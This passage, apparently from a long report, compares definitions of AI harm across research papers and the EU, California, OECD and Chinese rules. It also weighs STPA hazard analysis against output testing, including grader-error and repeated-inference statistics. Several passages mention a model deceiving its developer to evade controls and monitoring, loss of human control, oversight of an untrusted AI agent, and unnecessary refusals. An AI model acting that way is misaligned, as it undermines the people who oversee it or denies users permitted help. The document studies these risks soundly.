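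The York group wants engineers to add psychological harm, which it defines broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. In one of its examples, a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about American households led by grandparents, and the chatbot called the user a burden on society and ended with "Please die." The group also cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration". Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as physical or psychological.

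A less obvious example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. One study found considerable benefits, but warned that if Dora handled all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner. The pharmacy chain's assistant could do the same to its pharmacists, but the chain's three losses don't include their exhaustion. If the chain added it, the analyst would have a reason to examine the mix of cases in the pharmacists' queue as well as its length.

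The York definition of harm is broad enough to include brief frustration. Fearnley and colleagues chose a low threshold because a stricter one, such as a diagnosed mental illness, would exclude much of what users experience. They point out that this does not make every annoying chatbot unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if its risk of harm is unacceptable. But someone still has to define "unacceptable", which means making the difficult decision of how much distress a service may cause.

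The group uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in risk analysis, to show that existing methods could handle psychological harm. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the controls meant to prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls meant to limit them on the right. In the York example, the event is a toxic output from a chatbot, one cause is poor monitoring by the developers, and one consequence is psychological harm to the user. More adversarial testing might prevent the output, and limits on how much a person can use the chatbot might reduce its effects. The harmful output, which the laboratories use to define safety, is thus one event in a longer chain that ends in a loss.

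#### The case against including systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy, out of AI safety. They argue that engineers have no workable way to identify these harms, analyse them or judge whether the risk is acceptable, because the harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also worry that safety would come to mean avoiding anything undesirable. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". In their scheme, a safe AI system limits physical and psychological harm, and an ethical one also limits social, political and economic harms.

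The practical objection is strong for harms such as the erosion of democracy. A pharmacy's analyst could not estimate how much one chat assistant weakens a country's institutions, or design a control to prevent it. The objection is weaker for discrimination by a particular system. For example, researchers could detect the bias against Black patients in the healthcare-cost model by comparing its predictions with how ill the patients were. An analyst could write the hazard as "the service gives a patient lower priority than their medical need warrants" and look for its causes in the usual way.

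The York boundary also has an odd effect on whose harm counts. Fearnley and colleagues mention AI systems that have denied care to vulnerable families and led to wrongful arrests, and suggest that the victims probably suffered psychological harm. By this reasoning, discrimination becomes a safety matter when it distresses its victims. Someone may never find out that a hiring program rejected them because of their race, and so feel no distress. They have still lost a job, which STPA would let them list as a loss.

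#### How the meaning of safety has widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the same dispute without taking a side. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of what harm-related words mean. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children against someone weaker. It crept horizontally when people began using it for behavior in offices and online, and vertically when they began using it for acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

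Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has expanded to include systemic injustice and the possible extinction of humanity, which are new kinds of concern, and people's everyday emotional wellbeing, which is a milder one. Unlike the York draft, they include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in the traditional meaning of harm, so they count only milder psychological effects as an extension.

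They see advantages in the change. Analysts who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how those harms interact, and anyone writing a safety case has to state which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced the risk. But the change has divided researchers into factions, and it makes it easier for companies to present general improvements in their models as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli call the scope of safety "inherently political" because it affects who gets research funding, whose expertise governments value and what they regulate.

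#### Safety engineering as one part of the field

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes the broadest boundary of the three papers. Under its definition, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include research on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, as well as on terrorism and machines that escape human control.

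They object to two narrower definitions. The first restricts the field to catastrophes caused by future AI. They reply that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because similar material was in its training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields. The second treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that if this means more than that both fields try to reduce harm, it must mean that AI safety research has to use engineering methods. That would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

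Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their main argument on a comparison of three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The second applies the same test but considers only catastrophic harms, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm, because it never has to reject a good project for its subject or methods.

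This would follow if people could estimate the value of projects accurately and had unlimited time to consider them. Real funders have neither accurate estimates nor unlimited time, and a narrower field may help them compare similar projects. The argument also depends on agreement about what harm is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in a footnote that people working on AI safety generally take for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has occurred. Their definition therefore includes more harms but doesn't settle who decides what counts as harm.

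Their objection is weaker against STPA than against a rule that all AI safety research must be engineering. STPA can cover any kind of loss, and an engineer can use it without claiming that philosophers should stop working on AI safety. The York group's proposal concerns what to include in a system's safety assessment, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly address what a research field should study. A pharmacy's analyst could leave the decline of democracy out of an assessment, as the York group recommends, while a foundation pays other researchers to study it. The disagreement matters in practice when every assessment leaves out a harm and no one else takes responsibility for it.

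### Four public definitions

Governments and international bodies have also written lists of harms, and companies must use some of them regardless of what their stakeholders prefer. These lists differ in the kinds of harm they include and in whether a company has to count losses or harmful outputs.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act starts from losses. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

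- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the third outcome, unlawful discrimination can qualify even if nobody is injured or distressed, so the EU's list is wider than the York group's on this point. The words "directly or indirectly" also cover accidents in which a person acts on an AI system's mistake.

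Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers these reports. An amendment in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Freshfields notes that companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

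The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*. Companies report serious incidents only after they happen, so they don't have to estimate that probability, but they must decide which events are serious enough to report. DLA Piper reports that businesses have criticised the Act for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined.

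Some deaths are also reported to a different authority. In the 2024 text reproduced by DATUREX, Article 73 requires providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Separate EU rules on medical devices cover injuries. Anyone who counted only Article 73 reports could therefore miss many cases in which medical AI hurt a patient.

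#### California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also defines risk by losses but includes only very large ones. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

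The figure of 50 people is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the law counts only single incidents of a listed kind, which excludes many harms. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in separate accidents over a year, the deaths would not fit the law's definition. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

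According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers covered by the law must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Carlucci and colleagues give the deadline for an incident report as 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. California's legislators fixed the size of the loss, but each developer explains in its framework how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

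Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is injured, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This resembles a hazard in STPA, because the developer has to report a dangerous state before a loss occurs.

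Carlucci and colleagues find that the Californian and European rules both refer to loss of control over AI, but that neither defines it fully enough for regulators to apply it consistently.

#### The OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its definitions in 2024 so that governments could describe AI accidents in the same way. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harms are similar to the EU's, but they generally don't have to be serious. They include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

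The OECD's "AI hazard" is thus closer to what engineers call a near miss than to a hazard in STPA, which is a state of the system. In both cases, though, someone records a danger that has not yet hurt anybody. The OECD calls the largest losses "AI disasters". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, which compares the OECD's and the EU's definitions, finds that some of the systemic risks the EU associates with general-purpose models, such as disruption of critical sectors, are closer to AI disasters.

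These definitions do not require companies to count anything. Their influence depends on governments and researchers adopting them. The European Commission has partly done so by referring to the OECD's work in its draft guidance.

#### China

China's standard for generative AI services starts from outputs. The national cybersecurity standards committee published basic requirements, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and content that is not accurate or reliable enough for services such as medical information.

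A company that provides such a service tests it with its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and has to meet these limits:

| What the company counts | Limit in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to at least 1,000 sampled questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% |

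American chatbot developers have no comparable pass mark that they must all meet. Inspectors can easily check the Chinese limits, and the cap on unnecessary refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still meet the 90% limit, whether those answers were minor mistakes or dangerous ones.

The standard also shows how much the definition of harm depends on who writes the list. Its first group of risks includes inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A political dissident and a government official could agree on what a chatbot wrote but disagree on whether it was harmful. A high pass rate would show that the chatbot avoided what the official considers harmful.

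#### The same event under each definition

The pharmacy assistant's out-of-date dose shows how far the definitions differ. Suppose that the chain operates everywhere and that its answer matches the patient's record:

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California "catastrophic risk" | OECD | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes the old dose and dies | Yes | No | AI incident | Probably an acceptable answer |
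| The patient takes the old dose and recovers without serious harm | No | No | AI incident if she was injured, otherwise an AI hazard | Probably an acceptable answer |
| In a test, the model writes a forbidden sentence that no customer sees | No | No | Probably neither | An unacceptable answer |

Whether the chain had to report the death to a European authority would depend on how the law classified its assistant. The European definition would not cover the many cases in which patients received an old dose and came to no harm, although those cases might reveal the late records before anyone died.

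People who believe that a company has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to a national authority, and SB 53 requires California to let the public report critical safety incidents. Both routes depend on someone recognising that an AI system was involved. A patient who bleeds after taking the wrong dose may blame the medicine, and the husband whose drinking is mentioned in his wife's pharmacy record may never find out.

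## What each method has been shown to find and to miss

A list of losses or a content policy records what people want to prevent, but it does not show whether their method will find the causes in time. To test that, researchers would have to apply the method without knowing about a later accident, then compare their findings with what happened. Leveson writes that the process industry has very few scientific comparisons of STPA with older methods, and she considers one from a fertiliser plant the most useful.

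### The fertiliser plant

The process industry usually analyses hazards with HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team goes through a plant's design part by part and asks what could cause a deviation from intended operation, such as a loss of flow in a pipe, and what would follow. Jamal and colleagues (2022), whose study Leveson summarises, compared HAZOP with STPA on a system that removes carbon dioxide.

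Before the plant opened, people with decades of experience led a team from several disciplines through the HAZOP. Independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about alarms, interlocks, control actions and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A valve that supplied seal gas should have closed when a unit called the methanator shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had missed this requirement, and the omission contributed to the fire.

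A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its experts had long experience with the method but knew nothing about the fire, and they could use only information from before the plant opened. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. It still identified the causes of the incident and the corrections that people worked out afterwards.

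Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP team did worse on problems in the design of the automation and in how people worked with it, which are the kinds of causes STAMP leads analysts to look for. Leveson's examples include an automatic shutdown that works in all cases but one, and automation that shuts down downstream equipment while an operator is opening a valve.

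The study's strengths are that both teams were experts, neither knew about the fire, and the flaw had caused real damage. Leveson says most other published comparisons pair an expert HAZOP team with people who are new to STPA, and often use very simple systems.

The study covers only one plant and one incident. The researchers included John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. The STPA team did not know about the fire, so hindsight could not influence its analysis, but the people who compared its findings with the incident had to know what had happened.

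The choice of plant also favours STPA, because the HAZOP team had already failed to foresee the fire when the STPA team began. Suppose a plant has 20 serious flaws, and the company corrects the 18 that HAZOP finds. Only the other two can still cause an accident. Testing STPA against that accident may show that it finds something HAZOP missed, but not whether it would have missed any of the 18. To find that out, researchers would need to check every useful HAZOP action against the STPA results. Leveson lists many kinds of cause that the HAZOP team handled poorly, but none that the STPA team handled poorly. She also doesn't give the number of STPA recommendations, so readers cannot judge how much unnecessary work came with the useful ones.

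Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), an MIT thesis, compared STPA with an industry-standard method on one manufacturing process and favoured STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. This judgement was made after the incidents, so it lacks the fertiliser study's protection against hindsight.

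### First trials on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced them to STPA and an older method, FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), and asked how they might use each.

In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step can go wrong. They give each failure a score from 1 to 10 for severity, another for how likely it is to occur, and a third for detection, and multiply the scores:

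risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The interviews suggested that both methods could bring structure to work that companies often improvised, but they also revealed serious obstacles, especially the industry's fast pace. Most interviews lasted about an hour and recorded first impressions. The participants included 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers, although engineers would have to make many of the changes an analysis required. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They found that teams had little incentive to use the tools and underestimated the effort needed to build a robust system.

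The same group then tried both methods on models that generate images from text. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, or managed their release. They analysed three stages of a model's life: when its training data is prepared, when it is combined with other models in a product, and when an artist uses it. The lead author did one FMEA and one STPA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

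The researchers found hazards and failures that posed social and ethical risks, although they had not changed either method to look for such risks and knew little about the model's internal workings. This is useful evidence that analysts can start without access to those workings, but weak evidence about how much they will find, because the analyses were partial and the researchers had no later incidents to compare them with.

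*From Silos to Systems* adapts STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The guideline takes into account that people often cannot see how an AI system works, do not know exactly what it can do, and have to judge complicated outputs. Its developers found that STPA could help analysts detect potential sources of harm during both development and use.

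Barrett and colleagues, whose STAMP-based account of loss of control covers AI with unintended goals, wrote prompts that guide an analyst around a control loop, from the controller's rules and process model to the sensors and possible delays. At each point, the analyst considers how a feature of AI could weaken control. The researchers demonstrated the prompts on an example in which a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. The demonstration shows that analysts can use the prompts to produce scenarios, but it doesn't show how many important scenarios they would miss.

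### Missing names in the laboratories' published rules

Carlucci and colleagues tested hazard analysis on the public record of the AI laboratories. They used STPA to identify six losses and eight hazards, but their most specific findings about governance came from a related method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). Engineers use STECA on an outline of a system before the details are settled.

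The laboratories do not publish such an outline of their safety arrangements, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one for a generic laboratory from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They then checked whether each control loop in the outline was complete, whether someone had the necessary responsibilities, and whether the controllers could coordinate. They found about 50 points where the published record was incomplete or inconsistent.

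Four of the control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who has access
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents.

California's law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for them. The record also identified a controller with the authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but none with the authority to reduce it. Other documents described rules that the laboratory's systems would enforce, but didn't identify who wrote or updated them.

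An output test could not reveal any of this, because a model may refuse every harmful request in a benchmark even when nobody at the laboratory knows who is responsible for pausing it.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that a missing name in a public document doesn't prove that nobody is responsible for the job. They propose that reviewers then compare each requirement with other evidence, such as research on daily operations or accounts from whistleblowers, and mark it supported, violated or unknown. The unknowns become a list of things for laboratories to disclose. Someone inside a laboratory could probably resolve many of them by checking an organisation chart.

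Their work also gives a rare example of false leads. Alongside STPA and STECA, they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to look for ways normal variations in people's work could combine to cause trouble without anyone making a clear mistake. They kept four such patterns and discarded others, including one that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and another that was a matter of ordinary software quality management. They had only documents to work from, and FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work.

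### Different analysts and different lists

Carlucci and colleagues warn that results vary between analysts, and Rismani and colleagues say they can also change drastically with the chosen scope. Published analyses already show such differences. Mylius applied STPA to a plan for overseeing an untrusted AI agent inside a company and listed 18 hazards, while Carlucci and colleagues listed eight for a similar setting.

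Both analyses list six losses and treat loss of human control as the way a system becomes unsafe, but only Carlucci and colleagues also count it as a loss. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers, so even an analyst who knows the method well may classify the same event differently from one project to the next. Some of the variation reflects different purposes, and it need not matter if both lists lead to the same safeguards, but no one has shown that they do.

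Companies could turn disagreement between analysts to some use. If two teams work independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios exist in total:

total ≈ (scenarios found by team A × scenarios found by team B) ÷ scenarios found by both

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 different scenarios between them, so about ten have not been found. The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that every scenario is equally easy to find. At Moerdijk, two teams who both believed that the catalyst was harmless would probably have overlooked the same scenarios, and the calculation would have made their lists look more complete than they were.

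The analyses of AI also give managers little help in deciding what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because nobody has published the data needed to estimate how often they arise. They think numbers based only on public documents would look more reliable than they were, and leave the ranking to people inside the laboratories.

FMEA multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number, which can be misleading. A rare overdose might score 10, 2 and 5, and a daily spelling mistake might score 2, 10 and 5. Both have a risk priority number of 100, although no pharmacy would treat them as equally urgent. Multiplying the scores treats a severity of 10 as five times as bad as a severity of 2, which the scale doesn't justify.

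None of these studies of AI measured whether losses fell after a company acted on the results. Carlucci and colleagues also have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. The case for using STPA on AI therefore rests on its record in other industries and on the plausibility of the scenarios it produces.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes a lot of repetitive work, and Mylius suggests that language models could do a growing share of it. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios and another to sort them into groups. They warn that using the models this way may have affected which scenarios they considered.

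In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that guides a language model through the whole method. The model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For every control action in that structure, the tool creates four empty entries, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe action or explain why that type doesn't apply.

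This prevents the model from skipping a type of unsafe action. But the tool creates entries only for the controllers and actions the model has already listed. If the model leaves the weekend nurse out of the clinic's control structure, the tool will still produce a full set of entries, but none will mention the unread inbox.

The tool, run with models from five vendors, listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of this range may reflect differences between the systems. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since a model can describe the same danger several times.

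Comparing such lists is harder than it looks. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because they had used different names for the same controllers. Tetteh and colleagues replaced it with a measure of shared words, which leaves out common words such as "the":

similarity = words in both entries ÷ words in either entry

The tool counts two entries as a match if they share at least 40% of their distinct words. "Pharmacist replies late" and "pharmacist answers late" match because they share two of four. "Staff respond after the deadline" describes the same problem but shares no words with either entry, so it doesn't match. Comparing entries by meaning instead raised the share that matched by 43 to 61 percentage points for most parts of the analysis. An estimate of missing scenarios based on the overlap between two lists would be far too high if it relied on shared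 words.

Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse itself. They considered how an AI assistant could damage a safety analysis, for example by citing a standard that does not exist, writing a constraint too vague to test, or leaving no record of which model produced a result. They derived 29 rules for the tool from these hazards. A pair of strong models recovered 26 of the rules from a description of the tool's design, while a weaker pair recovered 15. Adding the 21 rules about the content of an analysis raised the mean safety score on 20 difficult test prompts from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve the score.

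The researchers report two useful disappointments. An early experiment seemed to show that a stronger set of rules made the tool cover all the dangers they were looking for, but the result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed conditions. They also compared a language model acting as a judge with a simple program that searched for particular words. The agreement between the two, on a scale called kappa, was only 0.39:

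kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.39 means the judge and the program agreed on about 70% of cases. At that level of agreement, they can't both be reliable measures of the same thing, and the kappa does not show which one was wrong.

The main results concern how stable the tool's analyses are and which safety rules they mention. They do not show whether a language model would have found the fertiliser plant's missing valve command. Testing that would be difficult because the accident may be in the model's training data, and removing a model's knowledge of it is harder than recruiting people who have never heard of the plant.

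### Asking the same question a hundred times

Output tests are easier to repeat than hazard analyses, but their results may change between runs because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) examined this variation in four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

Broadwater took 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. In a short test meant to imitate ordinary testing, each of the four models answered every prompt three times, and the average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. In a longer test, each model answered every prompt 100 times. All four gave some failing answers, the failures covered many more categories than in the short test, and each model had fewer prompts on which it never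 failed.

Arithmetic largely explains the last of these results. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, three answers have about a 6% chance of revealing a failure, and 100 answers have about an 87% chance. A short test is therefore a poor way to identify the prompts on which a model is unreliable, but it does not systematically underestimate the average failure rate. Three answers to each of 90 prompts estimate the same average as 100 answers to each, but less precisely.

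Broadwater found that the estimates settled down after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. More answers cannot make up for too few prompts, however. If testers choose prompts at random from a larger collection, the uncertainty in the measured rate has two parts:

variance = B ÷ P + W ÷ (P × n)

*B* measures how much the chance of failure varies between prompts, *W* is the average variation between answers to the same prompt, *P* is the number of prompts, and *n* is the number of answers per prompt. Increasing *n* reduces only the part that contains *W*.

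If a model fails half the time on a tenth of all prompts and never fails on the rest, its true failure rate is 5%. With 90 prompts and three answers to each, the typical error in the measured rate is about 1.9 percentage points. Collecting 100 answers to each prompt, or 9,000 in total, only reduces the error to about 1.6 points. Spreading those 9,000 answers over 900 prompts would reduce it to about 0.5 points. Testers who want an accurate average should therefore usually write more prompts. Repeating a prompt is useful when they want to know how a model behaves on that particular dangerous prompt.

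The definition of a failure made a larger difference in Broadwater's study. In the longer test, the judge could label an answer as harmful, as a failure to refuse, or as gibberish. These are the rates for two of the models:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 times |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 times |
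| Harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

Gemma often failed to refuse but almost never wrote gibberish, whereas GPT-OSS wrote gibberish about 6% of the time. GPT-OSS does better under every definition, but Gemma can appear about twice as risky or 11 times as risky depending on which one is used. Whether gibberish should count in a safety score depends on the use, because gibberish that would waste a poet's time could leave a patient without instructions in an emergency.

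The failure rate can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses words. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference for three of the models, but the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%. A laboratory that tested GPT-OSS at one temperature could therefore publish a rate that did not apply to a customer who used another.

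### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors can distort a low harmful-output rate even more than the choice of prompts. The best grader in Li and colleagues' study still disagreed with human experts on nearly 5% of responses. Its mistakes would affect a measured rate as follows:

measured rate = t × c + (1 − t) × w

Here *t* is the true rate, *c* is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and *w* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as harmful.

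If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly marks 2% of acceptable responses as harmful, the measured rate is 2.9%. More than two thirds of the responses it marks are acceptable. If the laboratory then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%, and the laboratory might conclude that an effective change had achieved very little.

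Testers can correct for these mistakes if people check a sample of the grader's work:

t = (measured rate − w) ÷ (c − w)

When harmful responses are rare, a small error in *w* can change the corrected rate a lot. In the example, if the testers estimated *w* as 2.5% instead of 2%, their corrected rate would be about 0.4% instead of 1%. They would need to check thousands of acceptable responses to measure *w* accurately enough, which offsets some of the work saved by using an automatic grader.

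A mistake that affects two models equally does less damage to a comparison between them. If the grader also misjudges one model's style, perhaps because that model writes longer warnings, even the ranking could be wrong.

### From test prompts to harm

Broadwater multiplies a model's failure rate by the number of requests to estimate how many failures a service would have. On the narrowest definition, Gemma would give about 5,400 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. This estimate, like the pharmacy's estimate of 600 a day, holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. If only one real request in 1,000 resembled the benchmark's risky prompts, Gemma would give about five harmful answers to such prompts per 100,000 requests overall. It would also give some harmful answers to ordinary questions, which the benchmark was not built to measure.

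The estimate also leaves out the damage from unnecessary refusals, which none of Broadwater's failure labels covers. OpenAI and the Chinese standard measure these refusals separately from harmful answers, but the two rates are not enough to decide how many unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer. That depends on what happens to the people involved, such as a pharmacy patient who misses a dose because the assistant would not discuss it.

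The output studies offer little information about what happens to people. Broadwater, Li and colleagues, and the OpenAI researchers who developed safe completions measured nothing beyond the model's response. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used real conversations about health but had no data on health outcomes. None of these studies shows that people are harmed less when they use a model that produces harmful outputs less often.

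Harmful outputs and losses are probably connected at least to some degree. A model that never explains how to make a weapon cannot help anyone in that way, and the connection is direct where the image itself is the harm, as with Grok. The connection could be much weaker for medical advice, because a grader would pass many dangerous answers, such as the pharmacy's out-of-date doses.

### An experiment to compare the two methods

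Researchers could compare hazard analysis and output testing by applying both to the same products before release and then recording what went wrong. Analysing a famous incident afterwards, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, would be a poor substitute, because everyone now knows what to look for. The experiment might work like this:

1. The researchers recruit 50 services that are about to launch, such as chat assistants for pharmacies, banks and schools.
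2. For each service, one expert team carries out an STPA and another runs output tests. They have the same information and the same number of hours, and they do not see each other's work.
3. Each team writes down the problems it expects, and an independent organisation keeps the predictions sealed.
4. For a year, the services record losses and agreed hazardous states, using their logs, complaints, and interviews with users who have consented.
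5. Judges decide which predictions match each incident, without knowing which team wrote them.

The predictions would have to be specific. "A patient receives the wrong dose" would match almost any serious incident at a pharmacy, so a team should also have to give a cause, such as a late record or a request for a rhyme. The researchers could mix invented incidents in with the real ones, and if a team's predictions matched many of the invented ones, they would be too vague. The researchers should also count each team's predictions, since a team that makes 1,000 will match more incidents than one that makes 50.

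Suppose the services recorded 60 incidents, with these invented results:

| | Output tests predicted the incident | Output tests did not |
|---|---|---|
| **STPA predicted the incident** | 15 | 21 |
| **STPA did not** | 9 | 15 |

STPA predicted 36 incidents and the output tests predicted 24. The 30 incidents that both teams predicted, or both missed, don't help show which method is better. Of the other 30, 21 were predicted only by STPA and nine only by the output tests. If the methods were equally good and the incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If one late record caused ten of the incidents, the researchers should count those ten as one. A company that relied on STPA alone would have missed the nine incidents that only the output tests predicted.

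Real companies would want to correct the problems before anyone got hurt, which creates the same difficulty as at the fertiliser plant. If a company fixed every problem the STPA team found, those problems would cause no incidents, and the experiment could not count them as correct predictions. Keeping dangerous findings secret for the sake of the experiment would be unacceptable.

The researchers could handle this by randomly assigning each service to receive the STPA results, the output test results or both at launch, or to continue with its usual checks. An independent safety monitor would read every prediction and immediately tell the company about any predicted problem that could cause death or serious injury. The researchers would then compare how often things went wrong in each group.

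Fifty services might be too few to compare serious losses. If 2% of services had a death or serious injury in a year, the researchers would expect only one such service among the fifty. They would learn more from counting hazardous states, such as a patient receiving an out-of-date dose.
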